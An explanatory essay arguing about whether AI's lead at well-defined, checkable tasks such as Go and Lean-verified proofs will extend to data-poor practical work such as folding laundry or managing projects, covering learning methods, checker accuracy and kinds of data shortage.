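# Data shortages in practical AI domains and the machine lead in well-defined optimisation

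## Two kinds of task, and the argument drawn from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced unevenly. Computers overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and in 2026 AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Over the same years, machines struggled with chores that most adults do with little thought, and with long, loosely defined work such as running a project. A common explanation is based on how AI systems learn. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, so a computer can play millions of games and learn from every one. Chores lack such a clear measure of success, and hardly anyone has recorded in detail how they do them. Some writers conclude that AI will stay far ahead of people in a few domains and unremarkable elsewhere, or that its progress will spread to other domains only slowly.

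### Go and laundry

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Both players see the whole board, the rules fix which moves are legal, and a count at the end decides the winner. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. A person had to put AlphaGo's stones on the board because, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence observes in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the program could choose a winning move but had no means of making it.

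Folding laundry has none of the features that make Go convenient for a machine. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University, writing in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), notes that a shirt may be inside out, a sleeve may be hidden under another garment, and lifting one corner of the cloth moves the rest. Companies have tried to sell folding machines for years. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) describes two of them. Laundroid cost 16,000 dollars, and the company behind it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate appeared several times at CES, the consumer electronics fair, but never reached a customer.

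The contrast has weakened in 2026. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry, with a 99.5 percent success rate and at 68 percent of a human worker's pace. The American start-up Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes that were new to it, where it handled 1,860 garments. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) adds that Memo worked without remote control for 99.8 percent of the time. That figure does not measure how many garments Memo folded properly. Competent machine folding therefore came about ten years after machines mastered Go, but folding is only one step of the chore. In October 2026 Fung wrote that no robot reliably handles the whole process, from carrying the basket to ironing.

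### Learning from examples and learning from scores

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values to improve the model's outputs. Two ways of training matter here.

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded examples of good performance. For example, a model might be given a position from a game between two strong Go players and, among all the legal moves, assign a probability of only 5 percent to the one the player made. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability slightly, then goes on to the next position. It seeks parameters that maximise the sum of log p(a | s), where s is a recorded situation, a is what the person did in it, and p is the probability the model gives to that action. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out in much the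 same way, by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Nobody has to judge who won the game or whether the text was good, but the method needs many records and trains the model to reproduce whatever they contain. The model can average out the mistakes of individual players, but nothing in the procedure pushes it towards moves that no player would have found.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training maximises their average score by strengthening whatever led to high scores. For example, the Go model might play a whole game against a copy of itself, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. Training then makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable. A single game is poor evidence, since the winner made bad moves too, but over many thousands of games the good moves appear more often on the winning side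 and the effects of chance cancel out. The method needs a great many attempts and a score for each, but it can work without human records.

Google DeepMind used both methods for AlphaGo, training it first on human games and then on thousands of games against versions of itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

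Sunday's laundry robot learned by the same two methods, but its data was harder to collect. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) describes how volunteers did household chores while wearing sensor gloves that cost about 200 dollars each and closely matched the robot's hands. The robot learned basic movements from these recordings, then practised on its own on the company's test rigs, correcting its errors. A Go program can play a whole game in less time than a person needs to pick up a sock. For the laundry robot, every recording took up a volunteer's time, and every practice attempt took up a robot's time and required some way to judge whether the shirt was folded.

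### Moravec's observation

People noticed the pattern long before AlphaGo. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that in perception and movement it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old". The observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and walking for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain does these things superbly and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people assume it is inherently difficult because they are not especially good at it.

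Go and laundry fit the pattern well, but they don't show what causes it, and they may not be representative of other tasks. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox by plotting how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people against how hard it is for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or telling how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers seldom discuss either group, and leaving both out guarantees an inverse relation among the tasks that remain. Narayanan adds that the paradox is a poor predictor of what machines will learn to do. Recognising objects in photographs is an ancient skill, and it was a stock example of what machines could not do until deep learning,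 run on graphics chips, made it routine from about 2012.

Evolution probably does explain part of the pattern. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) calls Moravec's account inadequate because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil amends the account by pointing out that the human genome, at roughly 400 megabytes, is much too small to specify the connections of a brain, which would take something like 100 terabytes. Natural selection therefore cannot have encoded the skill of folding cloth, but it could have produced a brain that learns physical skills well from little experience. In machine-learning terms, people have high sample efficiency at such tasks. A machine with a worse learning procedure can make up the difference by training on more data than a person meets in a lifetime, provided the data exist.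 Such data exist for language but mostly did not for handling cloth.

Physical Intelligence reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective and attributes the paradox to sparse data. People write down what they can put into words, but nobody can describe how the arm should move to scrub a greasy pan, so the web contains almost nothing about it. This explanation has an advantage over the evolutionary one because we can infer from it what would have to change for a hard task to become easy. But other factors should be considered too. According to Narayanan, the breakthrough in computer vision had to wait for suitable chips, although most of the scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s.

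### The argument

If the supply of scores and examples explains the unevenness so far, it may also help predict what comes next. The argument has four premises. In it, a "checker" is any procedure that judges an attempt, such as the rules of a game, a test program or a human expert, and a task is "checkable" to the degree that its checker is fast, cheap and accurate.

1. Machines surpass people at tasks where a checker can score attempts cheaply, accurately and in great number.
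2. Many practical tasks offer neither such scoring nor a large stock of recorded good performance.
3. Nobody can make good that shortage cheaply.
4. Skill gained on checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other tasks.

Conclusion: AI progress stays in narrow domains, or spreads beyond them slowly.

Writers who disagree about much else support the first premise. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) states as a rule that the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate. Narayanan tentatively offers the lack of a quick way to check a model's work as a better explanation than Moravec's. A model cannot write millions of legal arguments and learn at once which of them were good, as a chess program learns which games it won. However, progress at hard-to-measure work is also hard to see, so some of the apparent gap between the two kinds of task may come from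 the measurements, as Newman partly acknowledges.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the fullest case for the other premises. Reed doubts that superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best people at practically everything, will follow within a year or so once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Competence takes practice, Reed argues, and for most kinds of work AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. Much has been written about negotiation and management, but very little of it records the steps somebody actually took. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes. (GitHub is the site where programmers keep their code, and a Series B is a start-up's second large round of investment.) On this view, training a model on advice about a job is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the great exception,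 because the code programmers write is itself the work.

Reed considers and rejects two shortcuts, a more sample-efficient learner and simulation. Reed argues that efficiency does not help when there are no relevant data. This seems too quick, because there are usually some data, and people manage with very little, which shows that a much better learner is possible. Against simulation, Reed objects that a system confined to a data centre could not tell whether its simulated successes were real, and that some of the necessary information, such as what customers will want, does not exist until customers act. The point about customers is a serious objection when the task is launching a product, but it has little force for folding towels, since anyone can see whether a towel is folded.

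One of Reed's own examples counts against the argument. Reed prepares for weeks with strategy guides before playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, but the plans fail within minutes. This shows well how little theory achieves without practice. But Twilight Imperium has written rules and a winner, so the only shortage is of games played, and a computer could play against itself as often as the budget allowed. A shortage of attempts is a separate problem from a shortage of scores, and fixing one may not help with the other.

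Reed supports the fourth premise with evidence of how companies now train their models. Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to repair one observed failure. If transfer were strong, meaning that training on one task brought large improvements on others, it would be strange to pay for such narrow work. The inference is reasonable but indirect. A company might pay for targeted repairs even if transfer were fairly good, because they are the quickest way to sell a particular skill.

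The premises depend on one another more than the numbered list suggests. The first two alone imply nothing about laundry or management, because easy scoring might be only one of several ways to reach high skill. Premise 3 rules out producing the missing data or learning to do without them, and premise 4 rules out bringing in skill learned elsewhere. If either is false for some practical task, the argument fails for that task, even if the task has no checker of its own.

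The conclusion could also be either that progress will stay in narrow domains, which requires a nearly permanent data shortage, or that it will spread slowly, which requires only that data take money and time to collect. Reed defends only the slow version, and expects the missing data to arrive as businesses put AI to work. Premise 1 is also about surpassing people, not matching them. A robot that learned by imitation to fold as well as an ordinary adult would surpass nobody, but it could still change many jobs.

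### Two senses of "narrow"

A narrow system does one thing. The chess program Stockfish, running on a laptop, would easily beat the world's best player, but it cannot translate a sentence or add up a bill. A general system may attempt almost any task and still excel in only a narrow set of domains. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes current AI as broad in the range of tasks it attempts, and contrasts language models with AlphaGo, whose training in a single domain took it far beyond any human. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have since blurred that contrast. Reed's example of the second kind of narrowness is a model that can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but keeps losing at tic-tac-toe, a game that a beginner's program of a few dozen lines plays perfectly.

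The argument concerns general systems that do their best work in a few domains, but much of its intuitive appeal comes from Stockfish and AlphaGo, which are narrow systems, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. A chess engine's failure to fold a shirt is no evidence for premise 4, because the engine accepts only chess positions as input and its skill could not carry over. A chatbot's willingness to discuss any subject doesn't refute the conclusion either, since a system can be competent everywhere and superhuman only at proofs and code. A test of premise 4 would take a single system that can attempt both kinds of task and compare its performance on the practical one before and after training on the checkable one.

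## What makes a task a well-defined optimisation problem, and why machines win at it

Go is the most favourable case for premise 1, the claim that machines surpass people wherever a checker can score many attempts accurately and with little effort. Most tasks are harder to classify than a board game, so testing the claim requires an exact definition of the tasks it covers.

### The definition

A well-defined optimisation task consists of a set X of allowed answers and an objective function f that assigns a number to each answer. Solving the task means finding an x in X for which f(x) is as large as possible. To train or search on the task, a machine also needs a checker, which is a procedure that calculates f(x) from x using little compute.

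Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives an example from geometry: find the smallest hexagon that fits around 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. An answer gives the position and rotation of each small hexagon, 33 numbers in all. X contains every such list in which no two hexagons overlap. The score f(x) is the negative of the side length of the smallest hexagon that encloses them, so a smaller hexagon scores higher. A computer can test for overlaps and compute the length almost instantly, and comparing two arrangements doesn't require knowing the best one.

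Other tasks fit the definition with small adjustments. If an answer can only be right or wrong, as with a proof, f(x) is 1 or 0. In Go, an answer is a strategy for choosing moves, and f(x) is its average result against a given opponent.

Requiring a scoring procedure that takes little computation rules out some well-defined tasks, such as choosing the best first move in chess. White has only 20 legal first moves, and each leads to a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly from then on. Every move therefore has a definite score, but no computer can calculate those scores, so the choice can't be checked.

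### Two lists of criteria

Wei names five properties that make a task suitable for training:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a machine can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks many solutions to the same problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

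Wei concludes from these that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei calls this the "verifier's law". The reasoning is that training changes a model in many small steps, so fast checks allow more steps and accurate checks put more information into each one.

The word "law" overstates the evidence for this. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and that nearly all popular benchmarks from the past ten years have the first four properties. But Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. If researchers mostly build tests of checkable skills, most of the solved tests will be of that kind, regardless of what machines can do elsewhere.

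Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*. He writes that for a machine to practise a task, the environment must be resettable, so that the machine can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

The two lists overlap, but only Karpathy's includes resetting. Wei's properties describe the checker, while resetting is about whether an attempt can be repeated from the same starting point. A company can judge a product launch fairly well from sales figures, but it cannot go back to the day before the launch and try a different price. A robot practising folding needs a person or another machine to crumple the shirt again after every attempt. Karpathy's list has no equivalent of low noise, which is a major omission.

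A task's place on either list can change. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anybody can mark a mathematics competition in seconds. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but a computer can immediately run it against a good set of test cases.

### Specifiable, checkable and easy

People who say that machines do well at "well-defined" tasks often confuse whether a task is specifiable, checkable or easy. A task is specifiable if a programmer can write down the steps for doing it, and checkable if there is a good way to check the result. Whether it is easy depends on who is doing it.

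Karpathy uses the first two ideas to separate two eras of automation. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer could take over a job was whether the job was specifiable, as typing and bookkeeping were. With neural networks, programmers don't need to write down the steps. They supply an objective, and training searches for parameters that achieve it, so the best predictor is now whether the job is checkable.

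Being able to do a task, explain how to do it, and check the result are different things. Almost anyone can tell cats from dogs in photographs, but nobody can write down how. A computer can still check the answers against a set of labelled photographs. A proof of a hard theorem can also be checked, but finding one is difficult and nobody can write down how to do it. Anyone can recommend a diet, but checking the recommendation may take years.

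The difference also affects how to weigh the evidence for premise 1. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mainly on search and on rules for evaluating positions that its builders had written and tuned. Its victory is therefore better evidence of what people could specify than of what machines can learn from scores. AlphaGo Zero is stronger evidence for the premise, because its builders gave it the rules of Go but no advice on how to play well.

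### Guess, check and improve

Systems that exploit a checker run some version of the same loop.

A model produces a batch of attempts at a problem, choosing partly at random so that the attempts differ. The checker then scores each attempt. The system uses the scores to make better attempts more likely, and the loop repeats with a new batch.

Two common ways to carry out the improvement step are to change the model's parameters and to give the model better input. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, which takes the first approach, each attempt x shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to (r − b) ∇ log p(x), where r is the attempt's score, b is the batch's average score, p(x) is the probability that the model produces x, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. Attempts with above-average scores become more probable and below-average ones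 less probable. The second approach keeps the parameters fixed and includes the best attempts in the model's input when it generates the next batch.

The formula shows why Wei wants continuous rewards. With pass-or-fail scoring, if every attempt in a batch fails, every r equals b, the shift is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about 99 percent of batches of 100 attempts will contain no success. A score that ranks the failures gives the model something to learn from in every batch. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems also produces a graded score, but this helps only if the model already solves some of them.

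The loop doesn't use human performance as a reference, so its results can keep improving as long as better answers exist and the model sometimes finds them by chance.

### What errors in the checker cost

A success rate of one in 10,000 may be enough for a machine with a perfect checker, though it would be hopeless for a person. If the machine makes 50,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.7 percent. This leaves a 99.3 percent chance that at least one attempt succeeds and the checker finds it.

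Now suppose the checker passes one in every 1,000 wrong answers. The 50,000 attempts contain about 5 right answers and 49,995 wrong ones. The checker passes the 5 right answers along with about 50 wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of what it passes is right.

More attempts do not make a passed answer more likely to be right. If p is the share of attempts that are right, and the checker passes all of those and a share e of the wrong ones, then the share of passed answers that are right is p / (p + (1 − p)e), whatever the number of attempts.

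| Attempts | Success rate | Bad attempts wrongly passed | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 5,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |

The share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 91 percent if either the checker becomes a hundred times more accurate or the model is right a hundred times as often. Making a hundred times as many attempts does not change that share. The checker's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as the number of attempts, and it matters most on hard problems, where successes are rare.

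A checker that is too strict does much less harm than one that is too lenient. If it never passes a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones, the chance of ending up with a right answer falls from 99.3 to 92 percent. A machine can restore that chance by doubling its number of attempts, but more attempts don't make up for a checker that is too lenient.

Training a model on the attempts that a lenient checker passes makes the problem worse. In the example, ten out of every eleven passing attempts are wrong, so the model learns mainly to produce the kinds of errors the checker misses. Imperfect checkers for practical work routinely cause this problem, but it doesn't arise in Go because the rules always determine the winner correctly.

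### The record before language models

Performance on well-defined tasks improved steadily long before machines learned from scores. Programmers ran the loop themselves, changing a program, measuring it and keeping the changes that helped. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A 50-point advantage in Elo, the rating system chess players use, means scoring about 57 percent against the weaker side. Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in both games.

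However, Grace's figures also show that the speed of progress varies widely between tasks with clear scores. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation that firms use for planning and scheduling, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, although solutions are easy to check in both fields. Grace warns that selection may explain part of the difference, since people drew attention to mixed integer programming after it had improved so much.

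AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without programmers specifying how to judge moves or positions. Its neural network took a board position and returned a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, guided by the network, and usually found a better move than the network's top-rated one. Training then minimised (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a term that kept the parameters small, where v is the network's predicted result, z is the actual result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move.

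The second part of the formula is imitation learning without a human expert. The network learned to reproduce the moves its own search chose, and a better network made the next search stronger. The results of finished games kept the process tied to winning. The program played 4.9 million games in three days of self-play. A person playing five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play that many. People become strong at Go with far fewer games, so the program learned less efficiently than they do and won through the volume of its practice.

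AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied the loop to computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and a scoring procedure, and a language model proposes changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, stores the best ones in a database, and uses examples from it for the model's next proposals. The language model's parameters stay the same.

For Wei's problem of the 11 hexagons, AlphaEvolve reduced the best known side length from 3.943 to 3.931. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with complex entries in 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. When Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers 0.7 percent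 of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

Many of these gains are small, but they improve on the best results specialists had achieved. They also show an advantage of searching for an answer over learning a skill. Wei observes that AlphaEvolve can be seen as overfitting, which usually means that a model does well on its training problems and badly on new ones. This is not a drawback for an open problem, because the only aim is to solve that problem.

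### The proofs of 2026

AlphaGo Zero played only Go, and every AlphaEvolve run needed a scoring procedure written for the problem, but the results of 2026 came from general language models. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that the number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane can grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. Human mathematicians checked the proof, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or equipped it to search through proof strategies.

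Human checking is too slow for the number of results that followed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten further results, which took about $2,000 of computation in total. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's public chatbot.

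Much of this work is checked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Writing Lean proofs used to be slow work for specialists, but the models now do it. On 18 October, OpenAI's model found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was constructing a new auxiliary differential equation. Mathematicians had previously proved the conjecture only in two dimensions, and the new proof covers all dimensions.

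Checking a proof in Lean takes far less work than producing it. One of the October papers proves that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes up nine lines. A person who trusts Lean needs to read only those nine lines. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Claude to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) gives the proof's length as more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), more than 175,000 modules of the Lean code passed formal checks, including checks by two independent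 verifiers.

The new results also go further than a search like AlphaEvolve's can. The time needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and the usual school method gives an exponent of 3. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better. Trying out methods can reveal one that needs 48 multiplications, but no number of trials can show that 47 is impossible. That requires a proof, and Lean can check a proof mechanically even when it covers infinitely many cases.

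Progress on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, followed the same course. The standard algorithm needs about N log N operations for N samples. In October, OpenAI's model found a method that replaces log N by its 0.9999999999999th power, "give or take some 9's" (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Seven weeks later, a second proof lowered the power to about one half and showed that it can go no lower. Both results hold in a standard model that counts only weighted sums of two earlier values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger rebuilt the Lean proof on a personal computer in about four hours. As a test, the blogger also changed the power in the statement to one third, and the check correctly rejected it.

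Lean certifies that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians take it to mean and covers everything claimed in the accompanying paper. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but not the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

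Results without Lean proofs are less certain to be correct. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

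### How far the record supports the premise

These proofs support one part of premise 1: machines now outdo specialists at tasks with an exact checker. They are weaker evidence of why. The model wrote the Lean versions of the August results after the arguments were complete, and the local smoothing proof had no Lean version until a day after it was finished. In these cases Lean confirmed finished proofs and did not guide the search for them. The models' ability must come largely from earlier training, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to advances in pre-training, meaning learning to predict text, as well as in reinforcement learning. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the mathematical skill comes from practice on checkable problems. A model that had read all of mathematics and could reason well might prove theorems with fairly little such practice.

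A good checker also doesn't guarantee success. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, even though an attack either works or fails. The chatbot that keeps losing at tic-tac-toe also shows that someone has to put a task through the loop, or through something equally effective, before the machine becomes good at it. Premise 1 is best read as a claim about what happens once developers make a serious effort, and in that form it has held up well.

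### Sums and diets

Some tasks fit the criteria badly, and two of Wei's examples help to show which criteria matter most.

When training a machine, the time it takes to check an answer matters more than whether checking is easier than producing the answer. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, because the obvious check is to add them again, yet machines add perfectly. The procedure for addition can be specified, so nobody needs to train a machine to do it. Even if somebody did, a computer could check each sum in far less than a thousandth of a second.

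A quicker way to check a sum is to compare the remainders of the numbers after division by 9. This misses about one random error in nine. The check is useful for a clerk who rarely makes mistakes, but it would be nearly worthless for a system that produces thousands of wrong guesses for each right one.

Wei uses "Eat only bison and broccoli" as an example of a claim that takes a moment to produce and years to check. The set of possible diets is clear enough, but a trial needs many people, and chance and their other habits make it hard to isolate the diet's effect. People also disagree about what a good diet should achieve. Researchers could make the task far easier to check by measuring cholesterol after four weeks instead, but that would change the task, and the diet that scores best might not be the one that keeps people healthy for longest.

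### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the optimism about checkable tasks rests on the intuition that judging an answer is easier than finding one, which is true of Sudoku but not of every problem. In the halting problem, for example, anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Similarly, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but it is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

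One reply is that these examples compare two different jobs, producing one convenient answer and judging any answer. A checker does not have to judge every possible answer, because it can reject any program that does not obviously halt and require a proof along with the answer. Whoever wrote the program then has to supply something easy to check, and whoever multiplied the two primes can hand them over. There is also a general argument that checking need never be harder than producing. If a known procedure solves a problem, a checker can ignore the submitted answer, run that procedure and see whether a solution exists.

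Checking claims works well in mathematics, where proofs are available, but less well for a claim such as "this code has no security flaws". People can usually confirm a flaw quickly once somebody points it out, but confirming that there are none means ruling out every possible flaw, including any that a programmer has deliberately hidden where it is least likely to be found. A strict checker could reject any code that is too complex to prove secure, but that may not be practical for a company that needs a complicated product.

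Everyday experience is also a poor guide to how easy it is to check work. People tend to delegate tasks they know how to check, and they rarely learn about mistakes that everyone missed, so their impression that checking is usually easy comes from a biased sample of both tasks and results.

This dispute doesn't undermine premise 1, which concerns only tasks with an accurate checker that is quick and easy to run. It matters more for premise 2, because much practical work includes a promise that something will not go wrong, such as that a bridge will stand or that a contract has no loophole, and an inspector cannot confirm such a promise by looking at a few cases.

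### When the objective leaves something out

A task can satisfy every criterion and still be the wrong one to solve. Suppose a delivery company wants a schedule for its vans. An answer assigns each parcel to a van and orders the stops, f is the negative of the total distance, and a computer can score a schedule in a fraction of a second. A good optimiser will find shorter routes than any human planner. But because f measures only distance, its schedule may also give one driver an eleven-hour day, reach the company's most important customer last and send three vans past a school as lessons end.

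The company can add penalties for overtime and late arrivals, but somebody has to decide how many kilometres an hour of overtime is worth, and the checker cannot test whether that figure is a good choice. Drivers may also know things that nobody thought to include, such as which customers never hear the doorbell. Programs that doubled in speed every year found schedules much faster, but did not make it easier to define a good schedule. Grace similarly concludes from the history of algorithms that progress on well-defined measures tends to overestimate the progress people care about, since they also want software to be general, usable and easy to maintain.

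The faster Fourier transform is an example from the top of the field. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) calls the October method faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". The proofs count arithmetic operations but not the time spent moving data, which dominates in practice. Maier calculates that even a perfect implementation of the November result could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples, ignoring constant factors that the paper does not state. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep the old algorithm.

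Mathematicians also want a proof to give them understanding, which Lean does not score. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen writes that the manuscript for one of the August results, in Yuen's own field, dwells on routine preparation and introduces the crucial idea without remark. Yuen adds that the Lean proof provides no understanding. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the model's proof of it was impossible to read without AI help. OpenAI concedes much of this. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes how the company asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to work out what the proofs mean.

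## What a shortage of data consists of

In mathematics, a machine can learn from centuries of published work and use Lean to check a finished proof reliably. According to Premise 2, many practical tasks have neither a large record of good performance nor an easy way to score attempts. People often call this a "lack of data", but the phrase covers several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

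### Four shortages

The simplest shortage is of recorded examples. A new board game has only this shortage, because a machine could learn it through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

Job application screening provides too little feedback on whether decisions were right. A large employer may have millions of old applications, each with the recruiter's decision, and a model can read exactly what the recruiter read. But the employer learns only after a year or so whether a new employee was a good choice, and it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The archive can therefore teach a model to choose as the recruiters did, but it contains much less information about where they were wrong.

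Other tasks have plenty of records and quick feedback but too little coverage of rare situations. Suppose a group of hospitals has a million chest scans with confirmed diagnoses and wants a model to recognise a disease that shows up in one scan in a million. On average, such a collection would contain one case, with a 37 percent chance of none. Finding a hundred cases would take about a hundred million scans, nearly all of them showing conditions the model already recognises. Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty with unusual events on the road.

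The fourth shortage concerns knowledge that nobody wrote down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this "tacit knowledge" and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced nurse may notice from a patient's colour or breathing that the patient is about to get worse. The hospital may have millions of charts, such cases may be common, and the outcome is usually clear within a day. But if the charts contain only measurements such as temperature and pulse, a model trained on them has no access to what the nurse saw.

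Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a model can learn from examples without an explanation. Labelled photographs are enough to train a model to tell cats from dogs, since they contain everything the labeller was looking at. Similarly, a camera by a hospital bed would record much of what a nurse notices, even if the nurse could never put it into words. The hospital's remaining problem would be that it had too few recordings.

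ByteDance Seed (2026), the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, points out that recorded data usually omit the trial and error through which experts reach their results. A published proof doesn't include the approaches that failed, and a finished building doesn't show which drawings the architect threw away. Where a good checker exists, a model can do its own trial and error and rediscover some of the missing steps. The omission is more serious where there is no checker, because the model has only the finished work to learn from.

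Most practical tasks suffer from more than one of these shortages. In project management, for example, hardly anyone records a whole project from the manager's point of view, results arrive late, every project runs into something unusual, and managers learn much of what they know from informal conversations. Even a company that recorded a thousand projects in full would still need months to find out whether a model's own decisions were any good.

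### A shortage of data and a disputed goal

A task can also be hard to train for because people disagree about what counts as doing it well. This problem is separate from a shortage of data, and more data may not help with it.

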